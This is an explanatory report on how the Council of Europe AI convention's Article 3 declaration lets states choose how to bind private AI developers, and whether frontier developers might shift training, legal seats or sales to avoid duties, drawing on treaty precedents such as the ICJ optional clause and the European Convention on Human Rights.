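# Opt-in declarations and jurisdiction shopping by frontier AI developers

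## How a law reaches an AI developer, and what the developer can move

An opt-in declaration is a formal statement by which a state accepts a treaty duty that would not otherwise bind it. Jurisdiction shopping is a company's choice of the country or state whose rules burden it least. The two are connected in the artificial intelligence (AI) convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Each state that joins declares how it will treat private companies, so two neighbours can join the same treaty and impose different duties on the same company. The companies with the most at stake are frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

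The convention was not yet in force in October 2026, so nobody has seen whether AI developers would respond to it by moving their training, sales or legal seat to wherever the duties are lightest. The evidence has to come from data protection, corporate tax, biotechnology, and the AI laws and export controls that already apply.

### Signing, ratifying and declaring

A treaty comes to bind a state in stages, usually starting with signature. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive duties, but must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. To consent to be bound, the state ratifies the treaty by depositing a signed instrument with the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records. There is generally no deadline for ratifying, so the government has time to win approval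 at home and pass any laws the treaty requires.

Even a ratified treaty is not binding until it enters into force, which normally requires a set number of ratifications. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed sixty ratifications and then a wait of at least sixty days. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which supplies the general rules on treaties, opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. A company can therefore learn almost nothing about its duties from a headline that forty states have signed a treaty.

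States often attach statements when they join a treaty, and a statement's title does not settle its legal character. The International Law Commission's *Reservations to Treaties*, a 2011 guide from the UN body that works on codifying international law, defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", by which a state purports to exclude or modify the legal effect that certain provisions have on it. An interpretative declaration only clarifies how the state reads the text.

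Some treaties also provide for declarations that bind the states making them. A party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights may declare at any time that it accepts a committee's power to hear complaints against it from other parties. A state joining the protocol on children in armed conflict must declare the minimum age at which its army takes volunteers, though it chooses that age itself.

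An opt-in duty binds only the states that choose it, while an opt-out duty binds every party except those that refuse it. The International Law Commission treats a state's use of an opt-out clause on joining as a reservation that the treaty expressly authorises. A state that accepts an extra obligation, or picks between provisions where the treaty offers a choice, has not made a reservation, and its statement falls outside the Commission's guide on reservations. A state that has already joined may add a reservation only if the treaty allows it or no other party opposes it, whereas many treaties let a state accept an optional duty years later.

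The larger practical difference is that an inactive government is bound by the duty under opt-out but not under opt-in. A company that dislikes the duty therefore has to persuade ministers to refuse it publicly under opt-out, while under opt-in it only needs them to delay.

The treaty duty falls on the state, which has to implement it through new or existing domestic law. Developers are bound only by that law, which has to specify which companies it covers and may be narrower than the state's declaration.

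### Training, deployment and incorporation

A connecting factor is a fact that brings a company under a law. International law leaves states fairly free to choose which factors they use. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that a state may regulate wherever it has a "genuine connection" to the person or conduct, and that the usual grounds include territory, effects inside the territory, and nationality. Customary law has no rule for ranking competing claims, so several states can regulate the same company at once, and a company that escapes one state's law is still subject to the others'.

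A frontier developer has three things to place, and it can place each in a different country.

**Training** a model requires computers and staff, and the natural connecting factor is territory. A law can cover any company that runs a large training computation in the country, or any that employs researchers there. Engineers in one country can run a data centre in another, so a statute that covers only data centres gives a company a reason to rent computers abroad without moving its researchers.

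**Deployment** means offering the model to users. A law can apply to models offered in a particular market, as the EU's AI Act largely does, wherever the developer is based. Competition law has long worked this way. The US Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, covers foreign conduct that was meant to produce, and did produce, a substantial effect in the United States. European law has moved in the same direction. *The new EU "extraterritoriality"*, a 2014 article, describes conduct, nationality and presence as the established triggers of EU law and finds newer ones, notably in financial regulation, that reach conduct abroad.

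**Incorporation** determines a company's legal seat, and the matching factor is nationality. A well-drafted law seldom relies on the place of registration alone. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials, covers businesses organised under US law and those with their principal place of business in the United States. A US-based company that re-registers abroad leaves the first category but stays in the second until it also moves its head office.

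The factor determines which move works, so avoiding two laws against the same wrong can require different moves. The Transnational Litigation Blog gives the example of securities fraud. The federal statute applies if the purchase or sale takes place in the United States, wherever the deceit happened, while California's statute applies if the deceit happened in California, wherever the sale took place. Moving the sale abroad therefore avoids the federal statute but not California's.

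Lawmakers can attach duties to training and to deployment separately. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and wide-ranging proposal for governing these models, suggested licensing deployment and "potentially" development as well. Many laws deal poorly with the period between the two, when a company uses a finished model internally, for instance to write code or help design the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared how four frameworks treat this internal use. A proposed US federal bill could be enforced only once a system was released externally. The California and New York statutes mention internal use but don't define key trigger terms such as "extensively". The EU's act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for systems built solely for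 scientific research.

A developer can keep a model off a country's market and still run it there internally. If the law applies only to released models, the company can avoid the law's requirements without relocating and keep much of the model's value.

### How a developer can respond

A developer that dislikes a rule can comply with it. It can make a paper move, which changes the legal entity, the contract or the ownership but leaves the business where it was, or a real move, which relocates staff, computers or research. It can delay or withhold the product in that market while selling it elsewhere. Or it can threaten to leave and see whether the government gives way.

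In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat the subject as a sequential game between governments and companies. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the regulator either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by extending the law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company can then withdraw from the market. Within one country, the game can end in four ways: no regulation, compliance with products adapted to the local rules, partial evasion in which some companies comply and others do not, or withdrawal.

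A sensible company predicts the regulator's response before deciding whether to evade a law, so evasion is attractive only if the company expects the regulator to tolerate it. Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect companies to comply where evasion costs more than obeying or where they fear that the regulator will escalate.

Governments compete for AI investment, and companies play them off against each other. This may lead to national regimes that tolerate some evasion, to harmonisation by treaty or coordinated rule-making, or to separate national markets. One strict jurisdiction may also set the standard for everyone (the "Brussels effect"), as when Apple moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. An opt-in treaty doesn't fit neatly into any of these outcomes, because it harmonises the text but lets the duties differ between countries.

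The model is more useful for describing the order of events than for predicting what a particular developer will do, because "evade" covers both registering a new subsidiary, which takes a lawyer a few weeks, and relocating a research laboratory. It also fits threats to leave poorly, because companies tend to make them while the bill is still in draft, before the government's opening move.

### When a move pays

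A rough test separates the cheap moves from the expensive ones. Let A be the yearly cost that the move avoids and T the number of years for which it avoids it. Let M be the cost of moving, S the profit lost on sales, and R the new legal risk, counted as the likely loss multiplied by its probability. The move pays if

A × T > M + S + R

T is easy to overestimate because it lasts only until the regulator closes the gap (the enforcement step in the game above), not for the life of the law. R can be very large for a company leaving its home country, which has the most direct power over it. For example, Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US executive branch could use existing export controls to block a frontier developer's departure.

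The figures in this table are in millions of dollars and are invented only to illustrate the test. Complying with the rule costs the imaginary developer $20 million a year.

| Response | A | T | A × T | M | S | R | M + S + R | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper move: new legal seat, same business | 20 | 5 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 20 | Yes |
| Real move: laboratory and computers go abroad | 20 | 5 | 100 | 400 | 30 | 100 | 530 | No |
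| Rule follows the market; company changes its seat and keeps selling | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 20 | No |
| Rule follows the market; company stops selling | 20 | 5 | 100 | 5 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,505 | No |
| Rule follows the market; company holds back one product for a year | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | Yes |

The paper move saves far more than it costs, but only while the gap stays open. If the regulator closes the gap after one year, the saving falls to 20, which equals the cost. The real move would pay off over five years only if the rule cost more than 106 a year, over five times the assumed figure.

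A rule that follows the market changes the sum completely. Moving the seat avoids nothing, so A is zero and any expense at all is wasted. The developer can make A positive again only by giving up the sales, and with these numbers that pays only if the market brings in less than 19 a year in profit. Big markets are hard to walk away from. Holding back a single product is another matter, because the loss is small and the company can reverse it whenever it likes. (The last row assumes that the year's compliance cost all comes from that product.)

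Governments can use the same arithmetic to judge a developer's threat to leave. The threat is credible if the developer would gain from moving, and a government that can estimate M and S can often tell that the developer would not. But governments are frequently unsure of both, and threats are easy to make.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a rule made a developer move, one must first identify what actually moved, such as a registration, a contract, a team or a data centre. Announcements and forecasts are not enough. Lancieri and colleagues, for example, are predicting a move when they write that looser American rules "may serve as an invitation to shift operations to the U.S."

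The rule must also have caused the move. Timing is evidence of this, particularly if the company moved after the rule appeared and similar companies the rule didn't cover stayed where they were. It would be stronger evidence if the company reversed the move once the rule changed. The company's own explanation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm lobbying against a law has good reason to blame it for decisions made for other reasons, and a firm avoiding a law has good reason not to mention it.

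Finally, developers also choose sites for ordinary reasons, such as cheap power, available chips, investors and skilled staff, and these have to be ruled out. In the test, they are extra gains on the left-hand side. If the move would still have been worthwhile with A set to zero, the rule was not needed to explain it. A data centre built in a country with light regulation and cheap electricity is therefore, on its own, very weak evidence of jurisdiction shopping.

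Withholding a product is easier to establish, because anyone can check whether it is sold in one country but not another, though the reason may be disputed. Successful threats are the hardest to count, because the company stays where it is if the government gives way, and the evidence to look for is a change in the bill.

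## The Council of Europe AI convention and its declaration on private companies

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The European Union and eleven states outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, helped to draft it.

A framework convention sets out broad principles and gives states wide discretion in how to carry them out. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of this form to a 2020 study by a preparatory committee. The committee thought that detailed duties would be premature and might obstruct innovation, and that states would join a looser text more readily. Almost every article of the resulting treaty requires governments to "adopt or maintain measures"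 towards some goal. Article 3 determines how much of the treaty a government must apply to companies.

### Public authorities and the exemptions

Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the whole convention to the AI activities of its public authorities and of companies acting on their behalf. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is a guide to the treaty and not an authoritative interpretation of it, defines both terms broadly. A public authority is any body of public law, from a town council to a supranational organisation, or a private person who exercises official powers. A company acts on an authority's behalf when, for example, it works under a contract with one or delivers a public service for it. A developer that supplies a chatbot to a tax office therefore falls under 3(1)(a) for that work in every party, whatever the party has declared about companies in general.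 The limits are less clear, and Stoyanova expects disputes over what "acting on behalf" of the state means.

The convention also has three exemptions, and all of them matter to frontier developers.

A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The drafters limit this exemption to the security work itself, so if a developer sells the same model to an intelligence service and to the public, the treaty still covers the public product. It also covers ordinary policing, unless national security is at stake.

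The convention does not cover national defence at all. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which places defence outside the organisation's remit.

The convention exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to paragraph 34 of the Explanatory Report, however, systems that come out of such research must in principle comply once they are available, "including in regard to their design and development". The exemption therefore works more like a postponement, since the treaty is mostly irrelevant to a model before its release, but how the developer built it becomes relevant afterwards.

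Internal use is a harder case. The convention does not define "made available", so a company that uses its own unreleased model to write code could argue that it has made nothing available. A government could reply that writing ordinary business software isn't research, but that reply would be weaker if the model were helping to design the next model. Kwon and Casper found the same gap in other frameworks.

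### Two routes for private actors

Article 3(1)(b) covers private actors that Article 3(1)(a) does not. Each party must "address risks and impacts" arising from their AI activities in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. It must also choose between two ways of doing so and declare its choice to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, either when it signs or when it deposits its ratification.

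On the **chapters route**, the state applies Chapters II to VI of the convention to private actors. These chapters contain nearly all of the convention's substance, covering the protection of human rights and democratic processes, principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy, remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and risk management. Some provisions are fairly concrete. A party must give people an effective way to complain to an authority, must "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine, and must require testing before first use "where appropriate". Others, such as promoting digital literacy, have little to do with companies.

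On the **other-measures route**, the state takes "other appropriate measures" to fulfil the same duty, and the convention does not list what these must include. The Explanatory Report says that addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it, so the state has to act. However, the obligation "does not necessarily require additional legislation", and administrative or voluntary measures can be enough. A government could in principle meet its treaty duty with a non-binding code of conduct for developers.

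Stoyanova doubts that anyone can clearly tell the two routes apart. She expects a state on the chapters route to write the treaty's concepts, such as human dignity and reliability, into laws that bind companies, and a state on the other-measures route to have wider discretion. But the drafters' remark about voluntary measures applies to the whole duty in 3(1)(b), and so to both routes. Paragraph 20 of the Explanatory Report also supports her doubt, because the drafters accept non-binding guidance and industry agreements on self-regulation as possible ways to implement any part of the convention. A state on the chapters route could therefore rely on an industry agreement to meet many of its obligations, while a state on the other-measures route passed a strict statute.

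Critics on the other side objected that the treaty did treat public and private actors differently. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, had wanted a treaty addressed to "all stakeholders". It approved the draft unanimously in April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*, but regretted the imbalance between public and private. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, made the same complaint in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* and warned of a significant loophole.

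These two criticisms are compatible. The Assembly is plainly right that the treaty is firmer about public authorities than about companies. Stoyanova is comparing the two ways of covering companies. If she is right, the Assembly has, if anything, more to regret, since even the stronger-sounding declaration guarantees little.

The two routes still differ somewhat, mainly in what other states can ask about. Within two years of joining, each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's supervisory meeting, and explain what it has done about private actors. A state on the chapters route has accepted specific obligations, so other parties can ask, for example, whether a chatbot user has anywhere to complain. A state on the other-measures route has agreed only to take "appropriate" measures. The Conference also discusses the effects of the declarations. But it cannot punish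 anyone, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, so the difference will probably affect developers slowly, through politics and domestic law.

Neither route allows a state to reduce its existing human rights obligations. Stoyanova compares the arrangement with the European Convention on Human Rights, which already obliges states to protect people against some harms from private actors. A Council of Europe member that chose the other-measures route and then did nothing could still face claims under the European Convention.

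### Why "opt-in" is only half right

The duty in Article 3(1)(b) binds every party, and each state chooses only how to fulfil it, so the common description of the convention as opt-in for the private sector is misleading. In the International Law Commission's terms, this is a choice between provisions, and a state that chooses to take other measures has not excluded anything.

A state can't use a reservation to escape the duty either. Article 34 permits only one, which lets a federal state limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. That could matter for the United States, where state legislatures write some of the main AI laws, but the convention would still bind the federal government.

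The convention sets no default route for a state that ratifies without filing a declaration. Such a state would breach its duty to declare, and it would still have to address the risks from private actors. Under a true opt-in, by contrast, a government that does nothing leaves companies' legal position unchanged.

"Opt-in" is still a usable shorthand, because the detailed provisions of Chapters II to VI reach private actors only in states that choose this. A company that prefers vague duties has the same interest in a government's choice as it would under a real opt-in. However, states that choose otherwise still have some obligations concerning private actors.

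### Could a state move back to the weaker route?

Under Article 3, parties may amend their declarations "at any time and in the same manner". The text doesn't restrict the direction of a change or require a notice period. The lack of a notice period looks deliberate, because the Council of Europe's final clauses impose one elsewhere. A state that leaves the treaty, or withdraws it from one of its territories, has to wait until the first day of the month after three months have passed. A state that amends its declaration doesn't have to wait, and the Secretary General passes the new declaration on to the other parties.

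The better reading is that a state that has chosen to apply the chapters to private companies could later switch to other measures. One argument against this is that the drafters write in the Explanatory Report that they expect the approaches of states that have not chosen the chapters to "develop over time", as those states' regulation of the private sector evolves. But this is only an expectation, and the report's own preface describes the report as non-authoritative. A second argument is that switching would offend against the treaty's object and purpose, to which Article 3(1)(b) refers. That seems weak, because a state may lawfully choose other measures on the first day, and it's hard to see why that choice should become unlawful later.

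In practice, a government that had passed a statute to implement the chapters would have to repeal it before any developer noticed a difference, and parliament might refuse. Governments can also amend other-measures declarations, so a developer that moved somewhere because of one could not be sure it would last. The developer should therefore use a cautious figure for T, the number of years of relief, when testing whether a move pays.

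### How the negotiators got there

Companies were in the treaty from the start. The negotiating committee's Zero Draft of June 2022 applied to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", as Stoyanova shows from the text. It also gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to human review. A version dated January 2023 kept the same scope, according to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*, an analysis by a French academic chair on AI regulation. (Some accounts differ. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, published by a civil liberties group that leaked the Zero Draft, describes it as covering only the public sector. The likely source of the confusion is that one article, on accountability, applied only to public bodies.)

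Governments disagreed early about what the treaty should cover. In September 2022 the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gathered the first reactions. Japan found the scope "unclear and too broad". Switzerland wanted the text to distinguish the responsibilities of public and private actors and, where appropriate, to set specific requirements for governments. The Council of Europe's own anti-racism commission objected that the stricter rules covered only the public sector, since it thought discrimination by companies was no less frequent or damaging. Statewatch noted that the British comments, unlike several others, did not call for the treaty to cover the private sector.

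The main dispute was between the United States and the EU. *EU's AI ambitions at risk*, a summary of press reports posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an American push to limit the treaty to the public sector, with an opt-in for states that wished to extend it to companies. The EU opposed this and wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with at most an opt-out for reluctant states. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes this as a familiar trade-off, in which fewer states ratify a human rights treaty the deeper its obligations are. The negotiators badly wanted to keep the United States, Canada and Japan, while the European Commission insisted that the first treaty on AI could not leave out private companies.

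The published drafts record how the argument moved. In July 2023 the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped the phrase about public and private actors and applied simply to AI systems that could interfere with rights, democracy and the rule of law. By December, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) printed three rival versions of the scope article:

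- Option A applied the convention to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, and made no distinction between actors.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and entities acting on their behalf. For private entities, each party would only take "appropriate steps".
- Option C applied it to everyone on paper. Elsewhere in the treaty, however, it required all appropriate measures, including legislation, for public bodies, and for private ones only steps "to address progressively risks and impacts".

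The final Article 3 combines two earlier options, separating public from private as Option B did and taking the phrase about risks and impacts from Option C without the word "progressively". It also adds the declaration, which gave the Europeans a formal way to apply the whole text to companies without requiring the Americans to do so. This compromise was already in the text when PACE received it, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

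It is uncertain who conceded what, and when, because the drafting group met behind closed doors. Statewatch, citing the news outlet Euractiv, attributes the exclusion of civil society to an American request that countries' positions be kept private. When Stoyanova asked the secretariat for the preparatory documents in 2025, it replied that they were not open to the public. The drafts are good evidence of how the text changed, but the account of who wanted which version depends largely on anonymous officials talking to reporters.

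### What states have declared, and who has ratified

Only three signatories have declared how they will treat private actors. The Dutch government's Treaty Database reproduces their statements in its record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

Norway made its declaration when it signed the convention on 5 September 2024. In a single sentence, it undertook to apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. It did not specify which companies it meant or what law it would use.

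**Ukraine** signed on 15 May 2025 and chose the other-measures route. In a declaration that is also one sentence long, it promised to act consistently with the convention's object and purpose but didn't name any measure. A separate declaration excludes the territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control of it.

The EU made its declaration when it ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. It will apply the relevant chapters of the convention to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union, and will do so through its existing AI Act. Other EU law "may also apply". The EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces the proposed decision to join, with the declarations annexed for approval. The declaration adds no obligations for a company that already complies with EU law.

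Switzerland signed the convention on 27 March 2025 but has not declared how it will apply it to private companies. In its 2022 comments, it wanted the treaty to be exemplary on human rights, but also to leave room for innovation and set separate requirements for government. The other-measures route would fit the last two aims better than the first, and the government can put off the choice until it ratifies. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has also signed without declaring, as have the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan.

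The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026 the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's. The Council of Europe (2026) reports that Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June. Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe member states, five are other states, and one is the EU.

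The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU isn't a member. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from member states such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. No EU country has signed separately. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last required ratification. If the four remaining ratifications had come on 23 October 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 February 2027.

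Some websites misreport the treaty's entry into force. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, announced that the treaty had passed the threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France and Norway among others. The database shows no ratification by any of the three, and France is not listed as a signatory.

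### One chatbot developer in five places

Suppose that an American company trains a chatbot in Norway and sells subscriptions in Norway, Ukraine, the EU, Switzerland and India, which has not signed the convention. Suppose also that the convention is in force, that Norway and Ukraine have ratified it with their declarations unchanged, and that Switzerland has signed but not ratified it. This example uses two of the treaty's requirements, telling users that they are talking to a machine and testing the system before its first release.

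Norway's government must have measures that cover private actors on both points, though the phrases "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate" soften this duty. It will probably need a statute, which the developer will have to obey. Ukraine's government must address the risks appropriately, but it might do so with a voluntary code recommending notices and testing, which a developer could decline to follow without breaking any rule. In the EU, the AI Act applies to the developer because it sells there.

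The treaty imposes no obligations on the developer in Switzerland, which isn't yet bound by it, and it is irrelevant in India. Both countries may have strict laws of their own.

| Place | Position under the treaty | What the treaty requires about private actors | What the developer has to do because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Ratified, chapters route | Measures on every topic in Chapters II to VI | Obey whatever law Norway passes to implement them |
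| Ukraine | Ratified, other-measures route | "Appropriate" measures, possibly voluntary | Perhaps nothing compulsory |
| EU | Ratified, chapters route through the AI Act | Apply the chapters to AI that companies sell or use in the EU | Nothing beyond existing EU law |
| Switzerland | Signed, no declaration | Nothing specific until it ratifies | Nothing |
| India | Outside the treaty | Nothing | Nothing |

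The duties are clearly uneven, but a developer can almost never improve its position by moving training to another jurisdiction.

Moving training from a Norwegian data centre to an Indian one, which seems the most natural move, makes little difference under the treaty. The research exemption already covers training in Norway, apart from any testing that could affect people's rights. Once the company releases the chatbot in Norway, the model has to comply in principle, including in how the company designed and developed it, wherever the training took place. The location of training matters even less under the EU's wording, because the declaration refers to selling and using AI systems in the Union and doesn't mention training.

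Suppose Norway's rules cost the developer $10 million a year, of which $9 million goes on the product (notices, complaints, documentation and tests before release) and $1 million on trials with members of the public during development. Moving the training abroad would save at most the $1 million a year, or $5 million over five years, compared with the $400 million that the earlier example assumed for moving a laboratory and its computers.

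Norway could change this by going further than the treaty. Article 22 allows any party to give wider protection, so parliament could regulate large training runs directly, which would make the location of the data centre matter. The incentive to leave would come from that statute, and a state on the other-measures route could pass a similar one.

It is less clear whether a developer could avoid the rules by moving its legal seat. Norway's declaration covers "activities of private actors" but does not specify what connection to Norway they must have, so the implementing statute would have to do so. If the statute covered every company that offers a chatbot to people in Norway, moving the seat would not help. If it covered only companies established in Norway, the developer could close its Norwegian subsidiary and sell from abroad, which would be cheap and mostly paperwork. The EU's declaration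 does not allow this.

A small state has most reason to fear that a developer will respond by withholding its product. If the developer did not sell in Norway, it would avoid the full $10 million a year (it could stop the public trials too) but lose the profit from a country of fewer than six million people. Leaving the market would save it money if that profit were below $10 million a year. The result would be very different for the EU, which has some 450 million people.

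Norway has some protection against this because it adopts much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area. Under Article 27 of the convention, parties that are bound by EU rules apply those rules among themselves. If the AI Act comes to apply in Norway through the European Economic Area, a developer that already complies for the EU could serve Norwegian users at little extra cost. Ukraine and Switzerland are outside the area, so a strict declaration from either would have less support from EU law.

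## Older treaties that let states choose their duties

The AI convention lets each government decide how firmly to bind companies, and only three signatories have announced a choice. Treaties have offered states similar options for about a century. Their records give a fair idea of how many governments accept an optional duty, when they back out, and what persuades more of them to accept.

### The World Court's optional clause

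The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, decides legal disputes between states, but only if both sides have consented. Under Article 36(2) of its Statute, known as the optional clause, a state can consent in advance by filing a declaration, which lets it sue, and be sued by, any other state that has filed one. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) describes the clause as a compromise between small and middle powers, which wanted the Court to have compulsory jurisdiction over all states, and the great powers, which wanted to decide for themselves whether to accept it. Article 3(1)(b) of the AI convention came out of a similar bargain.

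Most states have never accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), or no longer do. *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) puts the number that accept it at seventy-five after Iceland's declaration of 26 February 2026. That is 39 per cent of the UN's 193 members. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom accepts it. The United Nations' register, *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, lists France and the United States among the states whose declarations have ended, and does not list China or Russia.

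France and the United States both left the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice because of particular cases. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and the Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory while it considered the cases. France ended its declaration accepting that jurisdiction in January 1974.

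The United States took longer to withdraw. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued over American support for armed rebels, the United States filed a notice excluding disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. But in its 1946 declaration it had promised six months' notice of termination, and the Court held it to that promise. On 7 October 1985 the United States gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction altogether. *Reaccepting the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* reports that the State Department's reasons included the weak protection provided by existing US reservations.

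Most governments that want less exposure can narrow their declarations instead of leaving. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, found that 58 of the 74 declarations then in force contained at least one substantive reservation. In May 1994, for example, Canada excluded disputes about its conservation measures in the Northwest Atlantic fishery, two days before a controversial law on the subject came into force. The next year Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas, Spain sued, and the Court declined the case because of the reservation.

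Canada went further in August 2023, two months after Iran had sued it. It now requires six months' written warning of any claim and can amend its declaration with immediate effect, so it has six months to exclude any dispute it is warned about. Britain and Latvia had already filed similar declarations. Penny concludes that Canada now controls whether any state can sue it this way. By the same reasoning, Britain, the only permanent member of the Security Council that still accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction, is probably bound by very little.

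The count of seventy-five therefore overstates how many states have bound themselves. The American exit also shows why notice periods matter. Because the United States had promised six months' notice, Nicaragua could still sue under the optional clause. Otherwise it could have relied only on a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, which covered far fewer disputes. The AI convention has no notice period for amending a declaration.

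### The same duty under two defaults

An acceptance rate of 39 per cent could mean that most governments dislike the ICJ, or that accepting takes effort. In *Treaty Options*, Galbraith (2013) separated these explanations by comparing similar duties that treaties offer in different legal forms. Many treaties include a clause sending disputes about the treaty to the ICJ. Some of these clauses apply unless a state opts out, while others apply only if it opts in. Because the court and the kind of duty are the same, a large gap in acceptance would suggest that the form of the choice matters.

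In *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, Hyvarinen summarises results showing that 80 per cent of states kept the Court's jurisdiction where a treaty let them opt out of it, but only a small percentage accepted it where they had to opt in. The UN's climate convention requires parties to opt in, and the Netherlands was the only one that had done so when Hyvarinen wrote.

Galbraith's explanation comes from behavioural economics. People tend to stay with whatever is presented as the existing state of affairs, even when changing would leave them better off, and she argues that states do something similar. Broude (2015), in *Behavioral International Law*, applies this "status quo bias" to treaty-making generally. He acknowledges that nobody can run experiments on states, and that researchers don't know how individual officials' biases combine into a government's decision,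 where they may cancel out.

A more mundane explanation, which doesn't rely on psychology, is that opting in takes a minister's time, legal advice and often a vote in parliament, and governments usually have something more urgent to do. Both explanations predict the same opt-in numbers, so we can't use those numbers to choose between them.

Selection is a more serious worry. Negotiators choose when to use opt-in clauses, and they may well use them where they expect the most resistance, so some of the gap would reflect the treaties' subjects and membership. Hyvarinen reports that the finding holds after accounting for other possible factors, but a study of existing treaties cannot remove the problem entirely.

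If the AI convention had applied its chapters to companies by default, with a right to opt out, and its 21 signatories had behaved like the states in Galbraith's sample, about 17 would have stayed bound. That estimate depends on the same 21 signing, which is doubtful because the United States reportedly pushed for an opt-in.

Galbraith also found that states join optional protocols, which are separate treaties attached to a main one, at much higher rates than they use opt-in clauses inside the main human rights treaties. Both require a positive act, so the default cannot fully explain the difference. A likely reason is that a protocol has its own name, signing ceremony and list of states that have not joined, which campaigners can use to build pressure. A one-sentence declaration in a depositary's database gets much less attention. She advises negotiators who want a strong treaty to avoid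 opt-in clauses, use opt-outs or ordinary reservations, and fall back on optional protocols if those fail.

Opinio Juris (2015), a blog on international law, asked whether negotiators notice the effect of the defaults they write. The negotiators of the AI convention seem to have noticed, since the Americans and the Europeans would probably not have argued over opt-in and opt-out unless both expected the default to matter.

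### From optional to compulsory in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1950, is the best precedent for the hope that weak declarations will grow stronger. Its rights bound every party from the start, but the means of enforcing them were optional. One declaration allowed individuals to petition the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened complaints, and another accepted the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights. The first took effect in 1955, once six states had made it, and the second in 1958, once eight had.

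The larger states waited years before making both declarations. Britain ratified the Convention in 1951 and accepted petitions and the Court's jurisdiction in 1966, at first for only three years. France ratified in 1974 and allowed petitions in 1981. Turkey, a party since 1954, allowed petitions in 1987 and accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1990. By then every party had made both declarations. Protocol 11, an amending treaty that every party had to ratify, abolished the choice on 1 November 1998, and since then anyone in a member state has been able to apply directly to the Court.

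Governments kept this choice for more than forty years. By the time Protocol 11 removed it, the holdouts had already accepted, so the protocol mostly made permanent what governments had agreed to one at a time. Pressure from other members had helped, and in the 1990s the Council of Europe expected new members from central and eastern Europe to accept petitions when they joined.

The Court also reviewed the declarations more strictly than the ICJ does. Turkey had tried to limit its acceptance to events on its own territory, which would have excluded northern Cyprus. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995) the Court struck out the limit and held Turkey to the rest of the declaration. The AI convention has no court that could strike out such a limit.

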